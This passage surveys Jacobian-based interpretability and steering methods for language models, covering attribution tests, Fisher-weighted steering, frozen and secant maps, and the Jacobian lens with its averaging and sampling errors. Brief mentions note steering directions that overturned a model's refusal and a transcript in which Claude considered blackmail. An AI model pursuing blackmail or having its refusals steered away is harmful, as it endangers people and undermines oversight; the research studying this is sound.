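Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recording the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of passages whose last word depends on distant context and one of German-to-English translation. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the first dataset, the average change was −1.32 with Fisher Scope, −1.28 with the best older method and −0.26 with random tokens. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10, an older method did better in one, and one comparison was inconclusive. Most of the margins were small, and the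 comparison slightly favours the Scopes because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older gradient methods.

Input × Gradient, one of the older methods, multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the matching entry of the gradient of the target's logit. The sum of these products is the token's contribution relative to a zero vector. Since the test replaces tokens with zero vectors, this sum is the tangent estimate of the test's effect on the logit. Semantic Scope uses the same gradient but not the displacement from zero, so comparing the two methods comes close to comparing contribution with sensitivity. Each had the better average in six of the 12 combinations. Perhaps including the displacement didn't help because zeroing an embedding is far too large a step for the tangent to be accurate.

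### Power iteration

The methods so far start with a readout or a list of candidates. We can also ask which directions at the cut produce the largest response downstream, without naming a behaviour first. For one prompt, this means finding the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\lVert Jv\rVert$. The answer is the leading eigenvector of $J^\top J$, also known as the top right singular vector of $J$. Power iteration finds it without building the matrix:

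1. Start with a random unit vector $v$.
2. Compute the Jacobian-vector product $w = Jv$.
3. Compute the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top w$.
4. Rescale the result to unit length, use it as the new $v$, and repeat.

Each round multiplies every component of $v$ by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the strongest direction soon dominates. In the two-dimensional example, the singular values are 1.68 and 1, so each round multiplies the ratio of the first component to the second by about 2.82. Three rounds starting from equal components give the direction $(0.999,\,0.044)$. Convergence is slow if the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but any mixture of the two directions then produces nearly the largest response.

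Each round takes one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product. If two nested reverse passes compute the Jacobian-vector product, a round takes one forward pass and three backward passes. To find several directions at once, one can apply each round to a block of vectors and make them perpendicular to one another afterwards. The output can be the logits, but researchers often use the activation at a later layer instead, which gives the directions at the earlier layer that most affect the later one.

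The sign of $v$ is arbitrary, since $-v$ gives a response of the same norm. However, finite steps along $v$ and $-v$ can have quite different effects, so both need testing. In steering experiments with Qwen3 models, some directions of this kind overturned a refusal and others changed only the formatting.

$\lVert Jv\rVert$ is a poor measure of behaviour. When the output is the logits, it weights every token equally, including thousands that the model would almost never produce. Suppose one direction raises only the logit of a token with probability 0.001, at rate 3, and another raises only the logit of a token with probability 0.3, at rate 1. Power iteration would select the first direction, even though the second changes the output distribution far more.

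### Measuring the change in the output distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. As a function of a displacement $\delta$ at the cut, the divergence between the old and new output distributions therefore has its minimum at $\delta=0$, where its gradient is zero. The leading term is quadratic:

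$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J, \qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, and it also converts a logit tangent into a probability tangent. Although the divergence is second-order, $G$ contains only first derivatives of the suffix. The score $v^\top Gv$ is the variance of the logit tangents $Jv$, weighted by token probability, so scoring one direction takes one Jacobian-vector product. For the two directions above, $v^\top Gv$ is 0.009 and 0.21, so the second moves the output distribution about 23 times as far, measured by KL.

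Shafran and Geva tested this prediction on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along 64 random unit directions at 14 strengths between 0.3 and 128. The predicted divergence closely tracked the observed divergence.

A large change in the output may still do nothing for a particular concept. Shafran and Geva therefore factor the first-order change in the probability of a concept's tokens. Because this change is a covariance, it is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

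$$r_c^\top\dot p = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\,Jv).$$

The subscript $p$ means that each token is weighted by its probability. The first factor, capacity, is $\sqrt{v^\top Gv}$ and measures how much the direction changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability the model already gives the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001. The third, alignment, measures whether the direction raises the logits of the concept's tokens in particular, and it can be negative.

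High capacity at a position doesn't guarantee a large effect. Shafran and Geva took a difference-of-means direction for green and computed its effect on the probability of "green" as the next word after "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14. At the earlier token "green", alignment was 0.88 and the first-order effect of pushing along the direction was 3.2 times as large as at the last position.

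They then compared the factors with the effects of interventions on 16,000 passages of web text. For 50 concepts, they pushed the activation along the concept's difference-of-means direction at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last position. They sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. This is good evidence that tangents can be used to identify where steering will work, because the factors were computed from derivatives while the effects were measured with finite pushes.

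The low responsiveness of rare concepts also limits steering. At strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%.

Shafran and Geva also used $G$ to improve steering with linear probes. They averaged $G$ over a concept's example texts, found the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and trained each probe within their span. The median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes apparently put much of their weight on directions that help detect a concept but barely affect the output.

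### Choosing a direction with few side effects

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the same matrix to choose a steering direction. They look for a displacement that raises a concept score by a set amount while changing the output distribution as little as possible. Let $q$ now stand for the gradient of the concept score at the cut, which one vector-Jacobian product provides. The problem is to minimise $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ subject to $q^\top\delta=\rho$. At the minimum, $G\delta$ must be proportional to $q$, which gives

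$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q.$$

Suppose $q=(1,1)$ and $G$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so a step along the first axis disturbs the output four times as much as an equal step along the second. The step along the gradient that raises the concept score by 1 is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which disturbs the output by $\tfrac12(4\times0.25+0.25)=0.625$. The formula gives $(0.2,\,0.8)$, which raises the score by the same amount but disturbs the output by only 0.4.

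In a real model, $G$ is nearly singular, so it has no stable inverse. Wang and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to $G$ before inverting it. They also fix the share of each step that lies along $q$, so the matrix affects only the rest of the step. Otherwise, steps in the formula's direction can approach the concept very slowly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three verb changes (run to runs, running or ran) in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered the model with each method until the new verb form reached a set share of the probability, then compared the KL divergence over all the unrelated tokens. The median divergence was lower than with five existing steering methods, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 at the early and middle layers of the two larger models. To measure how much the matrix $G$ adds, they replaced it with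 the identity matrix and kept the rest of the procedure. The median divergence was then 1.30 times as high on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times on Llama and 2.45 times on Qwen. The Qwen figure is less certain, since the version without $G$ reached only 23% to 36% of its targets and the comparison excludes the rest. The advantage was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the larger models. All three concepts are single-token changes of grammar, so the results provide little evidence about concepts such as refusal or honesty.

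Both groups find that few directions matter, but their counts differ. Shafran and Geva report medians between 23 and 47 for the four models. Wang and colleagues report medians of 3 to 6 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 18 to 131, depending on the layer, for the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Their low figures for the larger models may come from the prompts and the computation. They kept only positions where the three most likely tokens were all forms of the relevant verbs and together had at least 70% of the probability, which leaves few logits that matter. On the larger models, they also measured only within the 50 strongest directions they had found.

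Those 50 directions come from a method related to power iteration, which starts with 70 random vectors and needs 140 multiplications by $G$. Each multiplication takes two forward passes through the suffix and one backward pass, so each prompt needs 280 forward and 140 backward passes. The forward passes compute a central finite difference because forward-mode differentiation conflicted with the fused kernels. Wang and colleagues also keep only the 1,000 most likely tokens in the Fisher matrix.

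Steering then proceeds in 30 small steps. The activation changes at each step, so in principle $J$ should be recomputed each time. On the larger models, Wang and colleagues computed $J$ once, at the starting activation, and used it for all 30 steps. They report that recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date Jacobian.

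The finding is narrower than it may seem. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the comparison, and the estimates they recomputed came from finite differences and random vectors. Exact tangents would have less noise to add. They also held fixed only the Jacobian inside $G$, which affects the side effects of each step. The gradient $q$, which decides whether the step raises the concept score, came from a fresh backward pass every time. So an old estimate of the side effects can be good enough, but this doesn't show that an old gradient is. (Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far errors in $G$ and $q$ can change the chosen direction.)

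### Frozen maps and secant slopes

The tangent is not the only linear map one can extract from a run of the model. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, builds a map that reproduces the model's output exactly. Most operations in a transformer have the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. Attention multiplies the values by probabilities, RMSNorm multiplies its input by $1/r$, and a gated MLP multiplies one vector by a gate. Golden computes $A(x)$ during the ordinary run and then treats it as a constant when differentiating. The resulting Jacobian has one matrix $A_i$ for each input token, and the prediction is

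$$y = \sum_i A_i x_i.$$

For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error of this reconstruction was below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from the output. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B. Golden found that a few singular vectors account for most of each matrix and that many of these vectors correspond to recognisable tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the tokens included "most" and "first", both plausible next words.

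The frozen map reconstructs the output more accurately than the tangent does, but that doesn't make it better at predicting how the output changes. For $f(x)=x\cdot x$ at $x=3$, freezing the first factor gives a map with slope 3, and $3\times3=9$ is exactly the output. The tangent has slope 6, since both factors change when $x$ does, and $6\times3=18$ is twice the output. A third option is the secant, the straight line through two points of the function. Between $x=1$ and $x=3$ its slope is $(9-1)/(3-1)=4$. The table compares the changes these slopes predict when $x$ moves away from 3.

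| | Slope | 3 to 3.1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | | 0.61 | −8 | −9 |
| Frozen map | 3 | 0.3 | −6 | −9 |
| Tangent | 6 | 0.6 | −12 | −18 |
| Secant from 1 | 4 | 0.4 | −8 | −12 |

The tangent predicts the effect of a small push almost correctly, while the frozen map predicts only half of it. For a move to 1, only the secant between $x$ and 1 gives the correct effect. The frozen map correctly predicts the effect of removing $x$ because, in this one-dimensional case, it is the secant from zero.

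In a language model, the frozen map leaves out every effect that works by changing attention probabilities, gates or normalisation. In the two-key attention example, freezing the probabilities changed the output tangent from its correct value of 0 to 0.5. Golden states that the map is accurate only at the input itself.

Exact reconstruction is also a weak test of a map with thousands of dimensions. If $Ax=y$, we can add to $A$ any matrix that sends $x$ to zero. The reconstruction stays exact, but the predicted response to any direction perpendicular to $x$ can change arbitrarily. A map can therefore reconstruct the output exactly and still predict the effect of an intervention wrongly.

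*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses secant slopes to score input tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a reference in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token under study. $\Delta F$ is the difference between the two runs in the log-probability of a fixed response that the model has already written. DeltaTrace divides $\Delta F$ among the replaced tokens by working backwards through the network as backpropagation does, but it replaces each derivative with a slope between the two runs.

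An operation with a single number as input has an obvious secant slope. When two inputs change together, as the probabilities and values do in attention, Liang and colleagues split the joint effect equally between them, which amounts to using the mean of the two runs:

$$\Delta O = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V.$$

Suppose two probabilities change from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and the corresponding values change from $(1,\,3)$ to $(2,\,3)$. The output rises from 2 to 2.4. The change in values contributes $0.55\times1=0.55$ and the change in probabilities contributes $0.1\times1.5-0.1\times3=-0.15$, which add up to exactly 0.4. The same rule gives $x\cdot x$ its slope of 4, because the slope for each factor is the mean of the other, which is 2. The tangent gives each factor a slope of 3, and the frozen map gives 3 to one factor and 0 to the other.

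At the input, the contribution of token $i$ is the dot product of its propagated slope with the change in its embedding, and the contributions add up to $\Delta F$. The calculation takes two forward runs and one reverse pass, plus some recomputation to save memory.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. In one deletion test, where a lower score means a more faithful ranking of the tokens, DeltaTrace had the lowest average score of seven methods on 10 of them. The three tasks where another method scored lower all involved looking up several keys at once. On six tasks that hide the relevant sentences among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of those sentences than FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. The six other methods didn't include the ordinary gradient, so these results don't measure how much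 the secant improves on the tangent.

The contributions add up to the measured difference by construction, even if the individual shares are wrong. Suppose a score is the product $x_1x_2$, and both inputs are 1 in the original run and 0 in the reference. The difference is 1, and an equal split assigns 0.5 to each input. But replacing either input alone would lower the score by 1, so the shares correctly divide the effect of replacing both inputs without predicting the effect of replacing just one.

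## Averaging Jacobians over many prompts

A tangent from one prompt describes a direction's effect only in that context. The direction may raise the logit of "cannot" in one conversation and do nothing in the next, so a claim about its general effect needs evidence from many prompts. The simplest way to combine that evidence is to average the prompts' Jacobians. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues used an averaged Jacobian to read a model's internal states, a method they call the Jacobian lens. In their view, a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that context, and averaging isolates the general tendency. But averaging can also cancel effects that are large in every prompt.

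### The lens and its token vectors

Cut the network at layer $\ell$, and take as the output the residual stream after the last layer instead of the logits. The Jacobian from position $t$ at the cut to position $t'$ at the output is then a square matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The averaged Jacobian is its mean over prompts, source positions $t$, and output positions from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

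Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to a language model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer, which serves for every activation at that layer. To read an activation $h$, they replace all the later layers with the matrix and then apply the model's usual final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

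The product $J_\ell h$ is a tangent, the average first-order response to a push along $h$. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. They often differ from the word the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the top token was "orange" at a range of layers.

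Each vocabulary token $k$ also gets a vector in the residual stream at layer $\ell$:

$$v_k = J_\ell^\top w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. This is the vector-Jacobian product of the averaged Jacobian, with $w_k$ as the cotangent. Apart from the normalisation, token $k$'s score is the dot product of $v_k$ with $h$. Researchers also use $v_k$ for interventions, for example by adding it to $h$.

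There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors overlap and an activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sparse combination with no negative coefficients, typically of at most 25 token vectors, and call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The part of an activation inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same tools to a steering direction. It ranks tokens by the dot product of their vectors with the direction, and also approximates the direction by a sparse combination of token vectors. The ranking can list several near-synonyms because their vectors overlap, while the sparse combination may need only one of them.

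The lens has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this among the lens's limitations. For example, in a transcript where Claude was considering blackmail, the lens gave only the fragment "black".

### Computing the average

For each prompt, the program runs one forward pass and then $d$ backward passes, one for each coordinate of the final residual stream. Each backward pass starts with a 1 in its coordinate at every position, which sums the effects on all later positions. The same passes give the Jacobians for every layer $\ell$. With $d = 4{,}096$, fitting a lens on 1,000 prompts takes about 4.1 million backward passes, which the program runs in batches.

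The code therefore sums over later positions, although the formula above has a mean. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which extends the lens to Mamba, a different kind of language model, writes the estimator as a sum over output positions, then a mean over source positions, with equal weight for each prompt. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, warns that replacing the sum with a uniform mean over pairs of positions generally reweights the source positions. The change matters when prompt lengths vary. If all prompts have the same length, it only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation in the readout removes.

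The order of averaging and normalisation also matters. The lens averages the response of the residual stream and then normalises, which, as *REVEAL* points out, differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits. Suppose a push changes the final residual stream along a token's unembedding vector at rate 1 in one context and −0.5 in another, for an average of 0.25. If normalisation divides by 10 in the first context and by 1 in the second, the logit changes at rates 0.1 and −0.5, for an average of −0.2. The token's score in the lens and its average logit tangent have opposite signs. Computing the attribution score on each prompt and averaging the scores is a better way to measure a direction's average effect on a logit difference, and it takes one backward pass per prompt instead of $d$.

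### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn an activation into a ranking of tokens. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the activation, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. It assumes the model represents a concept along the same direction at every layer. This is roughly true near the output, because residual connections carry the vector forward, but it fails in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a bias for each layer to match the model's output distribution. It learns whatever correlates with the output, while the Jacobian lens uses derivatives to measure how changes in the activation affect the output.

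Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt that require an intermediate concept the model doesn't write down. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the other lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and association tasks, and substantial on the rest. On the multi-step questions, removing the component along the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the components along the other lenses' vectors.

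The lenses ranked in the opposite order at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor choice for predicting the model's output, but the best of the three for finding concepts the model uses to produce it. None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the layers, and all three gave the next token in the last few.

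These comparisons used Anthropic's Claude models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

### The verbal-report experiment

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the lens's vectors, which better readings alone don't prove. They asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. Before Claude answered, they swapped the item it had chosen for another from the same category at every token position. The replacement was never among Claude's ten most likely answers before the swap.

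For a chosen token $s$ and a replacement $r$, the exchange works as follows:

1. Find the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_r$ for which $c_s v_s + c_r v_r$ comes closest to the activation.
2. Swap the two coefficients and write the result back.
3. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Swapping the coefficients changes an activation with 5 on "soccer" and 1 on "rugby" to one with 1 on "soccer" and 5 on "rugby". When the swap used the lens's token vectors, the replacement was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

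The more informative part of the experiment used concept vectors built without the lens. To build each one, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the best sparse combination of 16 token vectors and the remainder, and repeated the exchange with each part.

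| Vectors exchanged | Share of the concept vector's variance | Replacement in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens token vectors | – | 88% |
| Concept vector, part inside the J-space | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Concept vector, remainder | About 93% | 5% |

Every exchange had the same magnitude, so the last two rows compare sensitivity per unit of movement. In the original concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, so it could contribute more than the table suggests. A second experiment makes this unlikely. Gurnee and colleagues injected each part into the activations and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

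The remainder's 5% effect fell to zero when they held the relevant lens coefficients at their original values through the later layers, so even this small effect depended on the token vectors.

This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions that control what the model names, because it comes from finite interventions rather than from the derivatives used to build the lens. But the lens was designed around naming concepts. The remainder could drive other behaviours, and Claude still wrote fluently with its J-space suppressed.

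### Variants of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the averaging method. They scored each variant by how well it recovered intermediate concepts and by how much removing its vectors changed the output.

- **Output layer.** They stopped at the second-to-last layer by default for Sonnet 4.5, since including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens.
- **Attention.** One variant holds the attention probabilities fixed.
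- **Output positions.** One variant counts only the effect on the present position, and another counts only the effect on later positions.
- **Estimator.** They tried the median of each matrix entry in place of the mean, and filters that drop prompts or positions with unusually large values.

The variants gave fairly similar results. Taking the mean at the second-to-last layer recovered intermediate concepts slightly better, and fixing the attention probabilities sometimes increased the causal effect, even though it gives the wrong tangent for a single prompt. Perhaps changes in attention depend so much on the context that they mostly cancel in the average and add noise.

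The lens beat both older lenses with only ten prompts, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it modestly. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, notes that the suggested number in the reference code is about 100.

### What survives the average

Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) set out which directions an averaged Jacobian favours, and why it need not resemble any single prompt's Jacobian. Take a direction that stands for agreement. In an ordinary conversation, a push along it raises the logit of "yes" at rate +1. In a conversation that begins by declaring an "opposite day", the same push lowers it at rate −1. If half of the prompts are of each kind, the average is

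$$\tfrac12(+1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0.$$

The averaged Jacobian shows zero effect for the direction, even though the direction has an effect of size 1 in every prompt. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't help, because zero is the correct average but doesn't describe any single prompt.

The same can happen across positions. A push might raise a logit at the next position and lower it at the one after. Ostrow and colleagues therefore break the response to a unit direction $v$ into three factors. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a position at the cut to the output $\tau$ positions later. (They count only later positions, starting at $\tau=1$, while the original lens includes the present one.) The factors are

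$$a(v)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert,\qquad \rho_\tau(v)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert},\qquad \rho_c(v)=\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}.$$

The first is the average size of the response. The second, coherence across positions, is 1 if the response is the same at every later position and 0 if it cancels within each prompt. The third, coherence across contexts, compares prompts in the same way. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel and only the length of the averaged response remains. The leading singular value of the averaged Jacobian is therefore

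$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\;a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The table works this out for four directions, two contexts and two later positions, with a single number as the output.

| Responses in context 1 | Responses in context 2 | Size | Coherence across positions | Coherence across contexts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
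| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The weak direction in the first row ranks above two directions whose responses are five times as large. In the last row, the averaged tangent has the wrong sign for the second context.

The mean squared length of the response to a direction $v$, $v^\top\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,v$, can't cancel this way, and it is 1 for the agreement direction. Reporting it beside the average would distinguish a direction with no effect from one whose effect changes sign.

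Averaging can also erase the ranking of directions. Suppose two prompts have diagonal Jacobians, one with entries 4 and 1 and the other with entries 1 and 4. Each has a clear leading direction, but their average has 2.5 in both entries and no leading direction, so a small error is enough to determine which direction ranks first. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if many Jacobians have the same decaying singular values, randomly assigned to directions, the singular values of their average all become equal.

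To see whether real models behave like this, they computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The texts included encyclopedia articles in six languages, code, poems, contracts and recipes. The mean Jacobian's leading singular values were separate from those of the individual Jacobians when plotted. Such varied texts probably lower the coherence across contexts, so the gap may be smaller for a lens fitted on a single kind of text.

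The theory also explains how the J-space can account for so little of the variance and still control what the model names. None of the three factors depends on how much the activation varies along the direction. Ostrow and colleagues construct cases where the selected direction explains almost none or almost all of the variance.

Their experiments are less conclusive. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three independent hidden variables, and adjusted how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed and how much its meaning depended on context. The averaged Jacobian ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run that varied persistence or speed. Results were noisier when they varied context dependence, and a variable designed to have no coherence across contexts was far more coherent in the trained transformers than predicted. The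 formula for $\sigma_1$ is an identity, so it holds for any network, but predictions of its factors from a task have been tested only in toy models.

### Long spans and looped transformers

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid measured cancellation at full scale. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times instead of using a longer stack of different layers. Wang and Reid studied two of these models: Ouro-2.6B, which applies 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which repeats a block of four layers (16 times in this study). They compared them with an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B.

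The scores here are the norm of the averaged Jacobian divided by $\sqrt d$, so the identity matrix scores 1. One layer before the output, Ouro's averaged Jacobian scored 1.24, close to the 1.3 to 1.5 measured for single prompts near the output. Over more than one full loop, the score fell to between 0.13 and 0.3 because the direction of the response varied between prompts. Looping isn't the cause, since Qwen, which has no loops, also scored only 0.46 over a span of 39 layers. There, the top token after applying the averaged Jacobian matched the model's actual output only 2% of the time.

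The matrix could still carry a particular concept. Wang and Reid used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...", which doesn't name Italy but requires the model to represent it. They applied the averaged Jacobian to an activation that represented Italy and checked whether they could still recover the concept. They also measured the cosine similarity between the result and the model's actual later state.

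| Span | Layers | Cosine with actual state | Carries "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to later target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from one loop into the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Across the loop boundary, the matrix predicted the overall state better than it did in Qwen but did not preserve the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of each loop to be readable as a token prediction. The model converts its intermediate concepts into that form, and the next loop converts them back nonlinearly, which one averaged matrix can't reproduce. A lens fitted to the model's final output produced only punctuation for the first three loops. With a separate lens for the end of each loop, the concepts appeared from the second loop onwards.

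In Huginn, the averaged Jacobian worked over only about two repetitions, regardless of the target. These failures show that an empty reading is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the span may be too long or too nonlinear for an average. They also show that overall measures, such as the norm or the cosine, are not enough to determine whether a lens is usable for a given concept. Intervening along that concept's vector is a better check.

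### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a different explanation of what the lens computes. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer states at the present and later positions. If we want the best linear prediction of $y$ from the activation $h$, ordinary least squares gives the slope

$$W^\star = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

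Stein's lemma says that if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and $y=f(h)$ for a smooth function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast, the average Jacobian of $f$ equals this slope. On this account, the lens is the best linear prediction of what the model will represent in its final layer at the current and later token positions.

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let $f(x)=x^3$, and let $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]=3$ whatever the distribution, while the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$, which is also 3 for a Gaussian. But if $x$ is usually 0 and takes the values 5 and −5 with probability 0.02 each, the slope is 25, because the outliers determine the fitted line.

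Yan and colleagues anticipated the problem and derived an exact formula for the gap, which is zero when the activations are Gaussian. They also measured the approximation's error in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks towards the output. But their total error is hard to interpret because it adds a squared error in the output to the squared norm of a difference between slopes, and the two have different units.

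The least-squares account has another gap, even for Gaussian activations, because the final-layer states depend on the whole prompt and not just on $h$. Suppose two positions hold the same information and later layers use only the first. The activation at the second position predicts the output perfectly, so its least-squares slope is large, but its Jacobian is zero in every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both gaps when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a lens for multi-token words. That lens compares the average activation just before a word with the averages for other words, and it can read "blackmail" as a whole. For the original lens, the least-squares account is a useful intuition, but it would turn a measure of effects into one of correlations. The factors of Ostrow and colleagues require no assumption about how activations are distributed.

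Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared norm of the Jacobians. In many of these pairs, a position affects its own output or a close neighbour's. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. They refitted the lens on the same 200 texts using only the strongest pairs, then counted the layers and positions at which a required intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 with the strongest 20% of pairs and to 22.0 with the strongest 10%, but fell to 16.5 with the strongest 1%. They describe the work as unfinished. It covers one model and reports no error bars, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

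### Sampling error

Cancellation is a property of the average over all possible prompts. Fitting on 100 or 1,000 prompts adds a second error, because a different sample would give a slightly different average. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, as did Wang and Reid. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies AI agents that give in to a majority, fitted a lens for Gemma on 100.

For a single attribution score, the standard error measures the sampling error. Compute the average score within each prompt, take the standard deviation $s$ of these values across $n$ prompts, and divide:

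$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The sample size is the number of prompts, because positions in the same text aren't independent. A thousand sequences of 128 tokens therefore count as 1,000 observations. If the mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.1 and an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 0.4, which leaves the sign unclear. With 1,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 0.14 to 0.26, and the mean is clearly positive.

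For a whole tangent, the error depends on the coherence across contexts. Suppose the response to a direction has the same length in every prompt. If its coherence across contexts is $\rho$, the average response is $\rho$ times as long as a single one, and the typical relative tangent error from sampling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho\sqrt n}.$$

| Coherence across contexts | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
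|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 315% | 99% | 31% |

This may be why ten prompts are enough for useful readings. The directions that dominate the lens are coherent, so they converge first. Incoherent directions converge much more slowly, so a researcher needs far more prompts to claim that one of them has a small average effect. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some prompts have much larger Jacobians than the rest. A few such prompts can dominate a mean, so the formula probably understates the error in practice.

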